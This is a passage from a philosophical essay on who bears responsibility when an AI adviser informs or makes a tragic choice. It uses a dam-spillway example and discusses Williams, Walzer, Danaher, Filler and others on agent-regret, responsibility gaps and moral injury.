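People who hold this view can agree that the operator was right to open the gate and that the dam's owner should pay for the six homes. But they think the operator must still answer for the resident's death, because the operator knew that opening the gate might kill someone and chose to open it. They think that no payment by someone else can discharge this responsibility, and that the adviser's part in the decision does not reduce it.

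In its most defensible form, the view is that the operator should acknowledge the death as a result of their own choice, and explain that choice to the family without using the machine as an excuse. On this version, nobody has to punish or resent the operator. Most of the argument for it comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams and the political theorist Michael Walzer, neither of whom was writing about AI.

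### Why a conflict of duties leaves something behind

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compared conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose the operator believes that the upstream reservoir is full and also that it has room for a staged release. Once a phone call shows which belief is false, the operator drops it and has no reason to regret losing it. But a desire can remain after someone decides against it. Someone who has to choose between jobs in two cities may take one and go on wanting the other for years.

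Williams thought that duties are more like desires in this respect. The operator ought to protect the town and ought to keep water out of the six homes. Opening the gate settles what to do, but it does not show that the duty to the households was a mistake. That duty still holds after the gate is opened, and the unmet duty is the moral remainder.

One might object that nobody can have two duties that exclude each other, because the idea is contradictory. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, sets out the principles that produce the contradiction. Applied to the dam, they are:

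1. The operator ought to protect the town.
2. The operator ought to keep the channel dry.
3. The operator cannot do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both of them.
5. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that the operator ought to do both things, but statements 3 and 5 imply that this is false. Williams avoided this contradiction by rejecting statement 4. On his view, the operator ought to do each thing, and could do each on its own, but it does not follow that they ought to do both.

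Beirlaen thinks this goes too far, because ordinary reasoning needs statement 4. If the law requires Smith to fight or do alternative service, and Smith is a pacifist who ought not to fight, people conclude that he ought to do alternative service. That conclusion depends on combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore keeps the principle only for cases where a person can meet both duties. This looks like the right change, and it keeps Williams's main point, so an operator who thinks "I owed something to both groups" is not confused.

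Consistency does not show that regret is appropriate, though. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The objection has force, since most defeated reasons give no cause for regret. A driver who takes the motorway instead of the prettier coast road, for example, need not regret it. At the dam, the theory of rights can supply the missing step. The reason for keeping the gate closed was a claim that particular people had on the operator, and those people, or their relatives, are still there after the claim is defeated.

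### The lorry driver

Williams described agent-regret in *Moral Luck* (1981), with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears of the accident can regret it, in the sense of wishing it had not happened. The driver also feels agent-regret, which a person can feel only about their own past acts and which includes the thought that they might have acted otherwise. A passenger in the cab would not feel it unless they came to think they could have prevented the accident.

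People will try to comfort the driver by moving him towards the passenger's point of view, and Williams says they are right to. But they would have some doubts about a driver who adopted that view too easily.

The driver may also express agent-regret by doing something for the child's family that he hopes will count as recompense, or at least symbolise it. Williams distinguishes this from paying merely because it would be unfair to leave the victim with the cost, which a person can do without regret. If the dam's owner sent the family a cheque and the operator never spoke to them, they would receive compensation but no expression of the operator's regret.

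The operator is in one way more closely tied to the death than the driver is. The driver never decided to put the child at risk, whereas the operator saw a 10% chance of a death on the screen and accepted it. But the operator can give the family a good reason for what happened, which the driver cannot.

### Dirty hands

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) argues that a leader can do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral wrong for having done it. He calls this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the idea to Machiavelli and credits Walzer with most of its present popularity.

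In Walzer's best-known example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, timed to go off within 24 hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong but orders it to save the residents. Walzer thinks sadness is not enough, because the politician has broken a rule he still accepts and is therefore guilty. St Augustine's soldier, by contrast, was sad about killing in a just war but did not think it wrong. In Walzer's view, the politician can show that he is a good man only by being willing to bear his guilt.

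Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, reply that a person who chooses the best available act is not guilty of anything. Some of them add that guilt is a useful feeling, since people who feel guilty about breaking good rules will break them less often. Walzer answers that nobody can feel guilty merely because it would be useful. People who accept the utilitarian explanation will tend to stop feeling guilty, and the benefit will then be lost. This is a good reply to the argument from usefulness, but it does not prove that the politician *is* guilty.

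Walzer discusses the custom of loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that no member knows whether they killed anyone. If the execution is rightful, he welcomes the trick because it spares innocent people a sense of guilt. But if a man believes the execution is wrong and takes part for some overriding reason, Walzer thinks the trick should not comfort him. If it does, he never held the belief seriously. An AI adviser can offer an operator similar comfort by letting them think that perhaps the program decided. Whether that comfort is harmless depends on whether the act was a wrong.

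Opening the spillway gate at the dam was probably not a wrong in Walzer's sense. His problem depends on some acts, such as torture and betrayal, being bad whatever the circumstances. Opening a gate is not such an act, and flooding a few homes as a side effect of saving a town is closer to what Augustine's soldier did. Walzer also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may be left with a duty to make reparations. That duty fits most forced choices better than guilt does.

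### Regret, an answer and blame

The view is therefore easier to defend if it does not rely on guilt. A person can regret a harm, owe someone an answer for it or deserve blame for it without the other two being true.

| Person | Agent-regret fits? | Owes the victims an answer? | Deserves blame? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger in the lorry | No | Only as a witness | No |
| Lorry driver | Yes | Yes, about what happened | No |
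| Dam operator | Yes | Yes, about what happened and why they chose it | No |
| Operator who had carelessly raised the display's cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walzer's politician | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Walzer |

Only blame requires a fault. A person has to answer for the harm only if they were its author, in Porter and colleagues' sense, or were at least closely involved in it. Regret is harder to demand, because people cannot feel it on request, but the family can reasonably be troubled if the operator seems to feel nothing.

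In practice, people confuse the three. "I opened the gate, and I'm sorry" sounds like a confession, and the owner's lawyers may advise the operator not to say it. The family then gets no explanation because everyone fears blame that nobody deserves. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should learn to respond without blame to people who have harmed someone through no fault of their own. It looks for guidance in tort law, which deals with compensation between private parties, and in restorative justice, where those who caused a harm and those who suffered it often meet to discuss it.

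### Delegation and command

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies this view to military AI. He argues that a commander who delegates a task, to a subordinate or to a machine, remains responsible for it. His example is a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy still relieves her of command, because her job included building a crew that could sail safely without her.

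A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon to attack certain kinds of target within set limits is in the same position. If the weapon acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, responsibility attaches to earlier decisions, such as how to test the weapon, what limits to set and whether to switch it on. Filler concludes that any accountability gap results from institutional choices, not from the technology itself.

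Sparrow would object that officers cannot control a machine that really chooses its own targets. Filler answers that commanders may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot reasonably foresee. If such a weapon does something nobody expected, the fault lies in having deployed it. This closes much of the responsibility gap, but only by ruling out the machines that created the problem. On this view, commanders also remain answerable for a well-tested weapon's known error rate, which seems right, since they accepted that rate in advance.

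Filler separates accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output. A good log may record the information a system considered and the options it rejected, often in more detail than a tired officer could recall. This record can be used as evidence to hold someone to account, but it is not enough by itself. At the dam, the log would show that the adviser calculated a staged release and left it off the screen, but somebody would still have to explain to the households why the cut-off was there.

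Filler makes a similar point about reliability. A program trained on city life may learn to flag some kind of behaviour as hostile. The same behaviour may be ordinary in the countryside, but the program will still flag it, as designed. Filler attributes the failure to whoever relied on the program's certification without considering where they were using it. He calls the general temptation a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approval steps let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not something they did.

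Filler holds that a commander who refuses an AI tool that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians may also have dirty hands. Suppose that strikes planned in the usual way kill ten civilians a month, and tests suggest that an AI system would reduce this to four. A commander who stays with the old method because nobody will criticise it is accepting six extra deaths a month to keep a clear conscience. But Filler says elsewhere in the chapter that a simpler, more predictable system may be preferable to an advanced but inscrutable one. The two claims are compatible only if the commander has good evidence for the lower figure, which tests in a city would not provide for a war in the countryside.

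Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority also makes it harder to say who "the human who decides" is. A captain trains her crew and can report that the ship is unfit to sail, but the dam operator chose neither the adviser nor its cut-off. Filler divides responsibility among several parties. Developers answer for foreseeable limits in the design, operators for their judgement on the spot, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws that govern it. By the same reasoning, the dam operator must answer for opening the gate, and the owner for the information the operator could see at the time.

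### Whether the one who harms must feel the weight

Some critics of autonomous weapons go further and argue that killing is acceptable only if the one who kills can feel the weight of it. They conclude that machines should not kill, because machines cannot feel this. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, for example, object that a military using such weapons outsources the moral burden of killing, since no soldier has the death on their conscience.

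Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects this argument because very few soldiers reflect on the value of life during a firefight, when most want to survive. Only some feel burdened afterwards. He quotes one drone pilot who had expected killing to change his life and found it was "like squashing an ant". Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so it does not decide anything. Whoever programs or activates it can understand the gravity of that act and suffer for it later. The distance between person and target is not new either. Since the early 1960s, navies have used a torpedo that seeks out any submarine within range, and soldiers have long fired into areas without knowing who was there.

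Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics can object to a machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgement without believing that machines decide as people do. They doubt that writing rules in advance, for targets nobody can yet identify, involves as much judgement as deciding to kill at the time. A soldier who fires into a wood still understands what it means to kill whoever is in it, and can take responsibility for that. They also argue that the older weapons had much less freedom in selecting targets than the AI systems that worry critics most.

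Heller is right that the permissibility of a killing cannot depend on whether the soldier actually suffers over it, because then a callous soldier's lawful shot would be wrong and a sensitive soldier's identical shot would be permissible. But Schwarz and Renic rely mainly on the capacity to understand and take responsibility, which callous soldiers still have. Both sides agree that the machine lacks this capacity and that some human has it, but they disagree about whether a person who acts hours or miles away exercises enough of it. Putting a person at the end of the process does not always help either. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on a US targeting programme in which staff could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

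### The cost to the human

The main objection to the view is that it asks too much of the person who decides. The philosopher John Danaher even treats the burden that Williams described as a reason to hand tragic choices to machines. (Operators also sometimes take the blame for failures of the system around them, but that is a separate complaint, about blame they do not deserve.)

The most serious drawback is moral injury, the lasting psychological damage that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes to be wrong. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) distinguishes it from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which overlaps with it but centres on fear, with symptoms such as flashbacks and a strong startle response. Moral injury centres on shame, sorrow and alienation. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who coined the term after working with Vietnam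 veterans, also applied it to people whose leaders had betrayed what was right.

Alexander, a US Navy officer, argues that people can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they work with. This challenges the claim, made by several writers, that autonomous weapons would protect soldiers from moral injury. He takes one argument from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool act as a single unit. This is the weakest part of the case, as Alexander partly concedes, because it could apply to any tool, even a stick. Reports from bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan are more persuasive. Soldiers named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for some that were destroyed, and occasionally risked their lives to protect one. Alexander also extends Williams's example to self-driving cars. If one killed a pedestrian, its owner would probably feel responsible even though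 the car was driving.

The argument is theoretical, and Alexander says that no data yet exist on people who operate autonomous weapons. It is also about what people will feel responsible for, which may differ from what they are responsible for. That strengthens the objection, because if operators already tend to feel responsible for more than they actually did, a doctrine that the human must always answer for the harm could make this worse.

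The opposite failure is also possible. Devitt describes a scale with moral disengagement at one end and moral injury at the other. Disengaged operators approve what the machine recommends and feel that the result has little to do with them. Human-like interfaces may encourage this by giving people something else to blame. At the other end, operators feel overly responsible for what a large system did. People near the middle remain engaged, understand their own part and can answer for it, and the view that the human must answer works only for them. Devitt suggests borrowing methods from workplace health and safety to track where personnel fall on the scale, so that an employer would treat a drift towards either end as a hazard to correct.

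Most of the available numbers come from drone crews, and they conflict. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15% of drone pilots had PTSD. Alexander cites one study that found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and a review that reports more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Heller cites research showing that drone operators have much lower rates of PTSD than soldiers in close combat. Part of the disagreement comes from the different comparison groups. Drone crews seem to fare better than soldiers in close combat, and about the same as other pilots or somewhat worse.

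These figures are a poor measure of moral injury because they mostly count PTSD and other psychiatric conditions. A crew thousands of miles from danger could feel little fear but a great deal of shame. Drone crews also control every stage of an attack, unlike people who supervise autonomous weapons. Devitt adds that most remote pilots suffer neither PTSD nor moral injury, though some do.

### Sharing the burden

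Defenders of the view can reply that the person who answers for a harm need not bear it alone. People should comfort Williams's driver, and they can do so without denying that he was driving. Walzer says that a leader's suffering sometimes needs to be "socially limited" as well as socially expressed. He distrusts the politician who suffers privately and forever, partly because such a person decides how much to suffer for their own wrongdoing. He prefers a definite penance that ends, though he admits that no institution exists to impose one.

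Filler describes moral injury as both a harm and a signal that violence still has gravity, and he warns against technology that would make killing feel like nothing. Distress over one killing may well restrain people from the next. But using an innocent person's distress as a safeguard is close to the utilitarian argument that Walzer attacked. If an operator did nothing wrong, the people around them should help them recover, even if their suffering might deter others.

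Some of that help already exists. Alexander recommends studying the US Air Force, which places chaplains and mental health staff inside units, including those that fly drones. The dam's owner could offer similar support on a smaller scale by saying publicly that opening the gate was the right decision, sending a manager with the operator to meet the family, and setting an end date for its inquiry. The people who designed the display could explain their part at the same meeting. This would share the burden by having each person answer for what they did instead of saying that "the system" did it.

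Support will not prevent every injury, and Alexander expects some operators of autonomous weapons to suffer one. Before people take such a post, employers should therefore tell them what they may have to do in it. Walzer thinks we probably have a right to avoid, if we can, positions in which we might have to do terrible things. An operator cannot use that right if they learn what the gate can do only on the night of the flood.

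## The view that machines should take such choices and no one be blamed

An employer could also spare people the burden by letting a machine decide. The usual objection, which appears on a 1979 IBM slide reproduced on the Blog of the APA, is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, treats this lack of accountability as sometimes an advantage. Some choices hurt whoever makes them, and other people often blame that person unfairly. A machine would not suffer in this way. Danaher thinks we should sometimes let it choose and accept the resulting responsibility gap instead of looking for a human to hold responsible.

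### Why tragic choices are common

Danaher defines a tragic choice as a conflict between moral obligations or values that no decision can reconcile, so the person deciding must sacrifice one. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. A rule that counts years of healthy life would favour the younger patient. But the doctor also has a duty to the older one, and Danaher follows Williams in thinking that this unmet duty leaves a moral remainder.

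He draws on the philosopher Lisa Tessman to give two reasons why such conflicts are common. First, people value many things, such as freedom, health and privacy, and no single scale measures them all, so a gain in one does not make up for a loss in another. Second, each person is unique and equally valuable, so saving one patient does not fulfil the duty to another. On this account, even giving to charity can be tragic, because money spent on deworming children abroad cannot help homeless people nearby.

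Critics might deny that values are plural in this way, or that lives cannot be compared. Danaher replies that it may be enough if these things *seem* true to people, or if people are unsure, because the doubt will trouble them anyway. This reply supports his claim that hard choices are painful, but gives less support to a claim he needs later, that holding people responsible for them is often unfair, since people can also agonise over a choice that has a clear answer.

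### Three ways of coping

People can deal with a tragic choice by denying that it is tragic, which Danaher calls illusionism. The dam operator might decide that anyone who lives in a spillway channel has accepted the risk of a flood. Such beliefs protect people's peace of mind and keep them from brooding so much that they cannot act. But the beliefs are often false, and someone who keeps meeting evidence against them may eventually break down.

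People can also delegate the choice. Danaher borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of legal authority, in which two farmers disagree about how to divide a field fairly. They ask an arbitrator, whose ruling replaces their own reasoning. To be useful, the arbitrator must specify a division rather than just tell them to divide the field fairly. But delegation may concentrate the burden on a few people, such as Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic posts all day so that other users don't have to. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions for themselves.

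Finally, people can make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. This develops moral judgement and openly acknowledges the harm the decision caused. But observers may punish someone merely for resolving the conflict in a way they dislike, and the person may blame themselves more than they deserve.

### What a machine changes

Danaher's main argument can be set out in five steps:

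1. Tragic choices bring distress, and often unfair blame, to whoever makes them.
2. Delegating a tragic choice to another person moves this burden without removing it.
3. Present-day machines feel no distress and cannot be morally responsible.
4. Delegating to a machine therefore removes the burden, as long as people do not trace the choice back to a human afterwards.
5. So there is sometimes good reason to delegate a tragic choice to a machine and leave the responsibility gap open.

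The condition in the fourth step is essential. If a hospital lets software allocate its ventilators and then disciplines the doctor on duty when a patient dies, the doctor has gained nothing. Danaher thinks most of the benefit comes earlier, from telling people that the choice is not theirs to make. Once everyone accepts this, blaming them later makes no sense.

He limits the argument to tragic choices. He says people should delegate these only if they are confident that the system is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs, and they should discuss the decision openly beforehand. They should also keep enough hard choices for themselves to preserve their moral judgement. The argument would not apply to machines that came to suffer over their choices.

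Even the first limit may exclude the dam. In *The case for outsourcing morality to AI*, an article for WIRED, Danaher describes tragic choices as those between options of equal or nearly equal moral weight. At the dam, the options are far from equal because opening the gate is clearly the lesser evil. A better example would be a dam where the operator has to flood one of two spillway channels, each with six homes in it. Most of the discussion below therefore applies to the dam only under Danaher's broader definition, which counts a choice as tragic if it leaves a moral remainder.

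The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, found it persuasive enough to complicate her view, though she expects to keep arguing that responsibility gaps should usually be closed. She suggests that similar arguments could apply to drone operators and to people who review police body-camera footage. But in these examples, as in Danaher's example of content moderators, much of the benefit of delegation does not require a responsibility gap. Software that screens traumatic footage spares people from watching it whether or not anyone is responsible for its mistakes. Facebook could automate moderation and still answer for every post the software wrongly removed.

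### Whether a lottery would do as well

If the aim is to relieve people of a choice, they could simply draw lots. Danaher takes this objection from the legal scholars Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky, who defend using lotteries in some legal decisions. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and it avoids judging whose life is worth more.

Danaher accepts that lotteries are often the right method and adds that computers can help run large ones. But he thinks many tragic choices should be based on reasons. A health service that divides money between hospitals and technologies must consider a huge number of facts, and the options are not equally good. A machine might find patterns in the data that no human could.

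This reply is right about unbalanced choices, since tossing a coin at the dam would raise the expected deaths from 0.1 to about 18. But it creates a problem for Danaher. When the options are evenly balanced, as with the two channels, a lottery is as good as an AI system and far easier to explain to the people who lose. Otherwise, some choices are better than others, and it is harder to see why nobody should be responsible for a bad one.

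The argument is most plausible in intermediate cases, where many different values matter and no option is clearly best. Even there, it is unclear what Danaher means by requiring a reliable system. Testers can measure how reliably a machine forecasts water levels by comparing its forecasts with the levels the river reaches. But if a moral conflict has no correct resolution, they can't count how often the machine resolves it correctly. At most, they could check that it gets the facts right and rejects options that are plainly worse.

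### Whether the person who delegates stays responsible

Somebody still has to decide to use the machine, and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues in *The Control Paradox* (2021) that people who delegate a decision lose none of their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher explains this with the example of hospital managers who have to divide money between treatments. They would be responsible for the result if they divided it themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) illustrates his view with clinicians who let software run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. On his view, they are as responsible as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard.

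Danaher agrees that the managers are responsible for choosing to delegate, but he gives three reasons why they need not be responsible for everything that follows.

He begins with the distance between the two decisions. He is right that the farmers may be justified in using an arbitrator even if the ruling turns out badly. But the arbitrator can explain the ruling and is to blame if it was careless, so responsibility has only moved to the arbitrator. The farmers also handed over their own dispute, whereas hospital managers hand over decisions about other people. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related "consent gap", in which no identifiable consent authorises the particular action a robot takes. If the dam's owner connected the adviser to the gate, the households could complain that nobody had asked them.

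Danaher adds that sympathy for people in tragic situations should make us slow to blame those who delegate the choice to a machine. That is right, but the same sympathy should make us equally slow to blame those who choose for themselves.

His last and most important reason is that he thinks nobody should be responsible for the outcome of many tragic choices, because it is unfair to expect anyone to resolve them. Delegation then loses nothing of value. But if he is right, a doctor who chooses between two patients deserves no blame either, and fairness does not require a machine. Danaher answers that our habits of blame are hard to change and that machines might change them. His case then depends on whether machines change how people feel. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that people can shed guilt more easily by delegating to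 a machine than to another person. Alexander, however, expects the owner of a self-driving car that killed someone to feel responsible anyway.

Other philosophers deny the responsibility gap that Danaher welcomes, or would fill it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not cause such a gap. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* would assign responsibility mainly to people who had control beforehand and expected to benefit. At an automated dam, that would be the owner. Danaher might object that this brings the burden back, but a company with insurers and a complaints department can bear it more easily than one employee on a night shift.

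Di Nucci seems right that delegators must answer for the outcome, at least when they could foresee the kind of harm involved, and Danaher seems right that they need not deserve *blame* for it. The two disagree less than they appear to, because both use "responsibility" to mean several things at once.

### Hiding behind the machine

A company could describe any awkward decision as tragic and then leave it to software. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone obscures their responsibility by having a technology take some action, and lets this deter others from demanding an account of the results. Danaher discusses their example of Facebook, whose automated system helped advertisers target antisemitic audiences. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had happened, citing the system's complexity. Yet Facebook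 controlled the system and profited from the advertisements, and automation had saved it the cost of human approval.

A more recent version of the complaint, published on AIhub, is that merely calling a system "autonomous" can deflect responsibility from the people behind it. The experiment by Feier and colleagues complicates Danaher's view, because if delegating to machines makes guilt easier to shed, it does so for careless managers as well as for doctors in impossible positions.

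Danaher replies that laundering is harmless when a choice is truly tragic, because nobody should have been responsible for it anyway. This does not answer the objection, because the laundering Rubel and colleagues describe prevents people from demanding an account, and someone may have to give an account without deserving blame, as the dam operator does.

Danaher's better reply is to require institutions to show in advance that the choice is tragic and that the benefits of delegating it outweigh the loss of human agency. Facebook would have failed this test, since no serious moral value supported the antisemitic targeting. The test would work only if someone other than the company applied it. It would also make a named body answerable for approving the system, so it would protect against laundering by closing part of the responsibility gap. For unexpected harms, he suggests paying victims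 from social insurance funds.

### Whether it helps to hide the trade-off

Machines may also make tragic choices harder to ignore. Danaher's example is COMPAS, a program that some US states used to predict whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The debate that followed showed that a program usually cannot be fair in every sense at once.

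Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In each group, 80% of those it flags reoffend, and it catches 80% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. No imperfect program can make all three of these rates equal across groups that reoffend at different rates, so a programmer has to choose a compromise that a judge could leave vague.

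Danaher accepts that machines can expose trade-offs in this way and that exposure is sometimes good. But he argues that designers can also build opaque systems, which combine many considerations without revealing how they weigh them. An opaque system might be preferable in a tragic choice, because it keeps the painful details from the people involved.

This is the least convincing part of Danaher's argument. If nobody can see how a system weighs lives or homes, it is hard to be confident that the system takes proper account of the trade-offs, as he requires. Nor can anyone tell whether it made a tragic choice or an ordinary mistake. Hiding a sacrifice so that people feel better also resembles illusionism, which Danaher considers the least morally attractive strategy.

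Above all, opacity protects the chooser at the expense of the person harmed. Lang and colleagues point out that a doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why it reached its diagnosis, which can undermine informed consent. A family told that "the system chose your house, and nobody knows why" has a worse answer than a family that lost a fair draw, who can at least be told that every household had the same chance.

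Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, would object even to a transparent machine that always decided correctly. Susienka argues that some decisions, such as a prison sentence or a refusal to fund life-saving treatment, are so serious that the person affected deserves a human who understands what is at stake for them and endorses the decision as their own. Someone who only reports an AI's output does not do this. Susienka concentrates on doctors, judges and citizens, whose roles give them duties to particular people, and on decisions that allow time for thought, so the argument is stronger for court cases than for emergencies such as floods.

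Danaher is concerned with what a tragic choice does to the person who makes it, and Susienka with what the person affected deserves. An institution can sometimes meet both concerns. A hospital could choose between two equally needy patients by lottery, and a doctor could then explain to the losing patient's family why it used a lottery. Susienka might still want the doctor to choose, but it is hard to see what the family would gain if the doctor had no reason to pick one patient over the other.

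In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener also thinks that people can be answerable for harm without being at fault, and concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Danaher cites a European Commission report that lists five responsibility gaps, which deserve different treatment because his argument may not justify them all.

| Gap | What is missing | Acceptable in a tragic choice? |
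| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Yes, if nobody was at fault |
| Accountability | Someone to give a public account of the harm | No, because victims can ask for reasons even when nobody is to blame |
| Compensation | Someone to pay | No, though the payer need not be the chooser |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to make the machine avoid or limit harm | No, because Danaher himself requires a reliable system |
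| Virtue | People who are disposed to take responsibility for what machines do | Only for the choice itself, and not for testing or approving the machine |

### Other reasons to welcome a gap

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps even where no choice is tragic and nobody feels distressed. Suppose a government can let either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid, and both would make the same kinds of mistakes equally often. Most people would prefer the officials, since someone would then be responsible for each mistake. Mainz and colleagues see a reason to prefer the AI system, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. Officials who wrongly refuse aid may lose their jobs or feel guilty. Even if neither happens, they argue, being responsible for the wrong makes the officials' lives worse in one respect.

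To support the last claim, they imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, has been in a fight with Dora. One wrongfully attacked the other, and both have the same injuries. The parent should hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody will ever find out. The example is persuasive, but the parent may be hoping that Anna is not a violent *person*. Replacing officials with software would change what the officials do without improving their characters.

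One objection is that automation also prevents people from being responsible for right decisions. Suppose that a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10. Officials who are right only four times in ten then average −2 per decision, while the machine, which cannot be responsible, scores 0. Mainz and colleagues use this sum to show that automation can score higher. But by the same sum, officials score higher than the machine if they are right more than half the time, and those who are right nine times in ten average +8. Mainz and colleagues also doubt that right and wrong decisions count equally. They may be correct, but a wrong decision would have to count more than nine times as much as a right one for the machine to score higher than officials who are right nine times in ten.

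Proponents of this view claim only to have found one reason for automation, which other reasons may outweigh. That reason is weak in most forced choices, because a person who takes the lesser evil does nothing wrong. If Walzer is correct that some right choices still leave a person guilty, the reason would apply to those choices too.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, questions the value of blame. Philosophers have argued that blame deters wrongdoing, teaches people to notice moral reasons, or protests against a lack of respect. Gogoshin thinks that our practices of blame also do considerable harm, and that AI does not threaten the aims that matter, such as encouraging responsible behaviour. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to an older one about how much reactions such as resentment matter. This scepticism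 fits forced choices well, since there may be no disrespect to protest against. But it does not excuse the companies that deploy AI, because Gogoshin also holds that the people and agendas behind these systems matter more than the systems' opacity.

### When the machine only advises

Danaher's argument offers the dam operator little relief, because the operator still makes the choice to open the gate, with advice from a machine. If they tell themselves that the machine really decided, they are practising illusionism.

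Lang and colleagues discuss a closer case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist used the machine to work out what to believe, whereas Di Nucci's hospital managers handed over a task. Lang and colleagues conclude that he keeps his ordinary responsibilities as a doctor but should not receive all the blame for a joint decision.

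Lang and colleagues take the term "responsibilisation" from Danaher but recommend that everyone involved share it. The hospital and its staff would explain the system's use to patients and answer for past harm. The developers would try to anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. All of them used or sold the system knowing that it was opaque and would sometimes be wrong. Lang and colleagues think that refusing to take on this responsibility would be wrong but not blameworthy, an odd combination borrowed from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. They leave open whether the scheme suits other fields, though it seems to fit a dam with an owner, an operator and a software supplier. Their model apology, in which the radiologist says he is sorry to have "failed" the patient, should change, because an operator who took the lesser evil on good information did not fail anyone.

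*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, found that limiting what overseers can do may improve safety but risks undermining their moral responsibility. People did not necessarily feel less responsible when useless options were removed, as long as they still had a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* also warns that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" instead. An operator kept at the controls with only a pseudo-choice would have the distress and blame that Danaher wants to remove, without the control that might justify them.

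A dam owner who shares Danaher's concern could more simply write a rule. It might tell the operator to open the gate whenever keeping it closed would cause at least 20 times as many expected deaths as opening it. The operator would still have to check the readings and ask about other options, but would not have to decide alone how to weigh the town against the channel. This is close to what Raz's arbitrator does for the farmers, and the people who wrote the rule could explain it to the households. Letting the adviser open the gate by itself would be much harder to defend, because a system that does not show a staged release as an option fails Danaher's own standard of reliability.

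## The view that blame belongs to those who left no good option

On the fourth view, an inquiry should look for blame in decisions made long before the flood, such as the choice of what the adviser would show the operator and what it would leave out. If the operator had only bad options because other people had carelessly removed or hidden the good ones, those people are to blame for the flooded homes and the drowned resident. The operator may still owe the family an explanation, and the dam's owner may still owe money, but neither obligation implies fault.

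The view is about blame and does not affect what the operator should have done. However reckless the earlier decisions were, keeping the gate closed would still have put 40 people in grave danger.

### Bad, mad and cooked apples

When soldiers kill civilians, armies tend to blame a few "bad apples". Devitt takes up the phrase from the political scientist Neta Crawford and describes three kinds of people who may cause such harm:

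- Bad apples intend it, like a soldier who murders prisoners.
- Mad apples have lost the capacity to judge what they are doing, perhaps after too long in combat.
- Cooked apples are good people whose organisation has put them where they cannot decide well. Others then blame them unfairly for the result, or they suffer moral injury.

Devitt is mainly concerned with cooked apples, and with AI that takes over perceiving, remembering and reasoning from the people who choose targets. In a medical example she gives, developers trained a program during the covid pandemic on scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the program learned to predict serious illness from a patient's position. A doctor who saw only the prediction couldn't have noticed the error. Programs that explain themselves in fluent sentences may make such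 errors harder to notice, because people readily accept a clear explanation even if it leaves out the program's limits. An officer who disagrees with a program must either follow it without knowing why or reject it and perhaps do worse.

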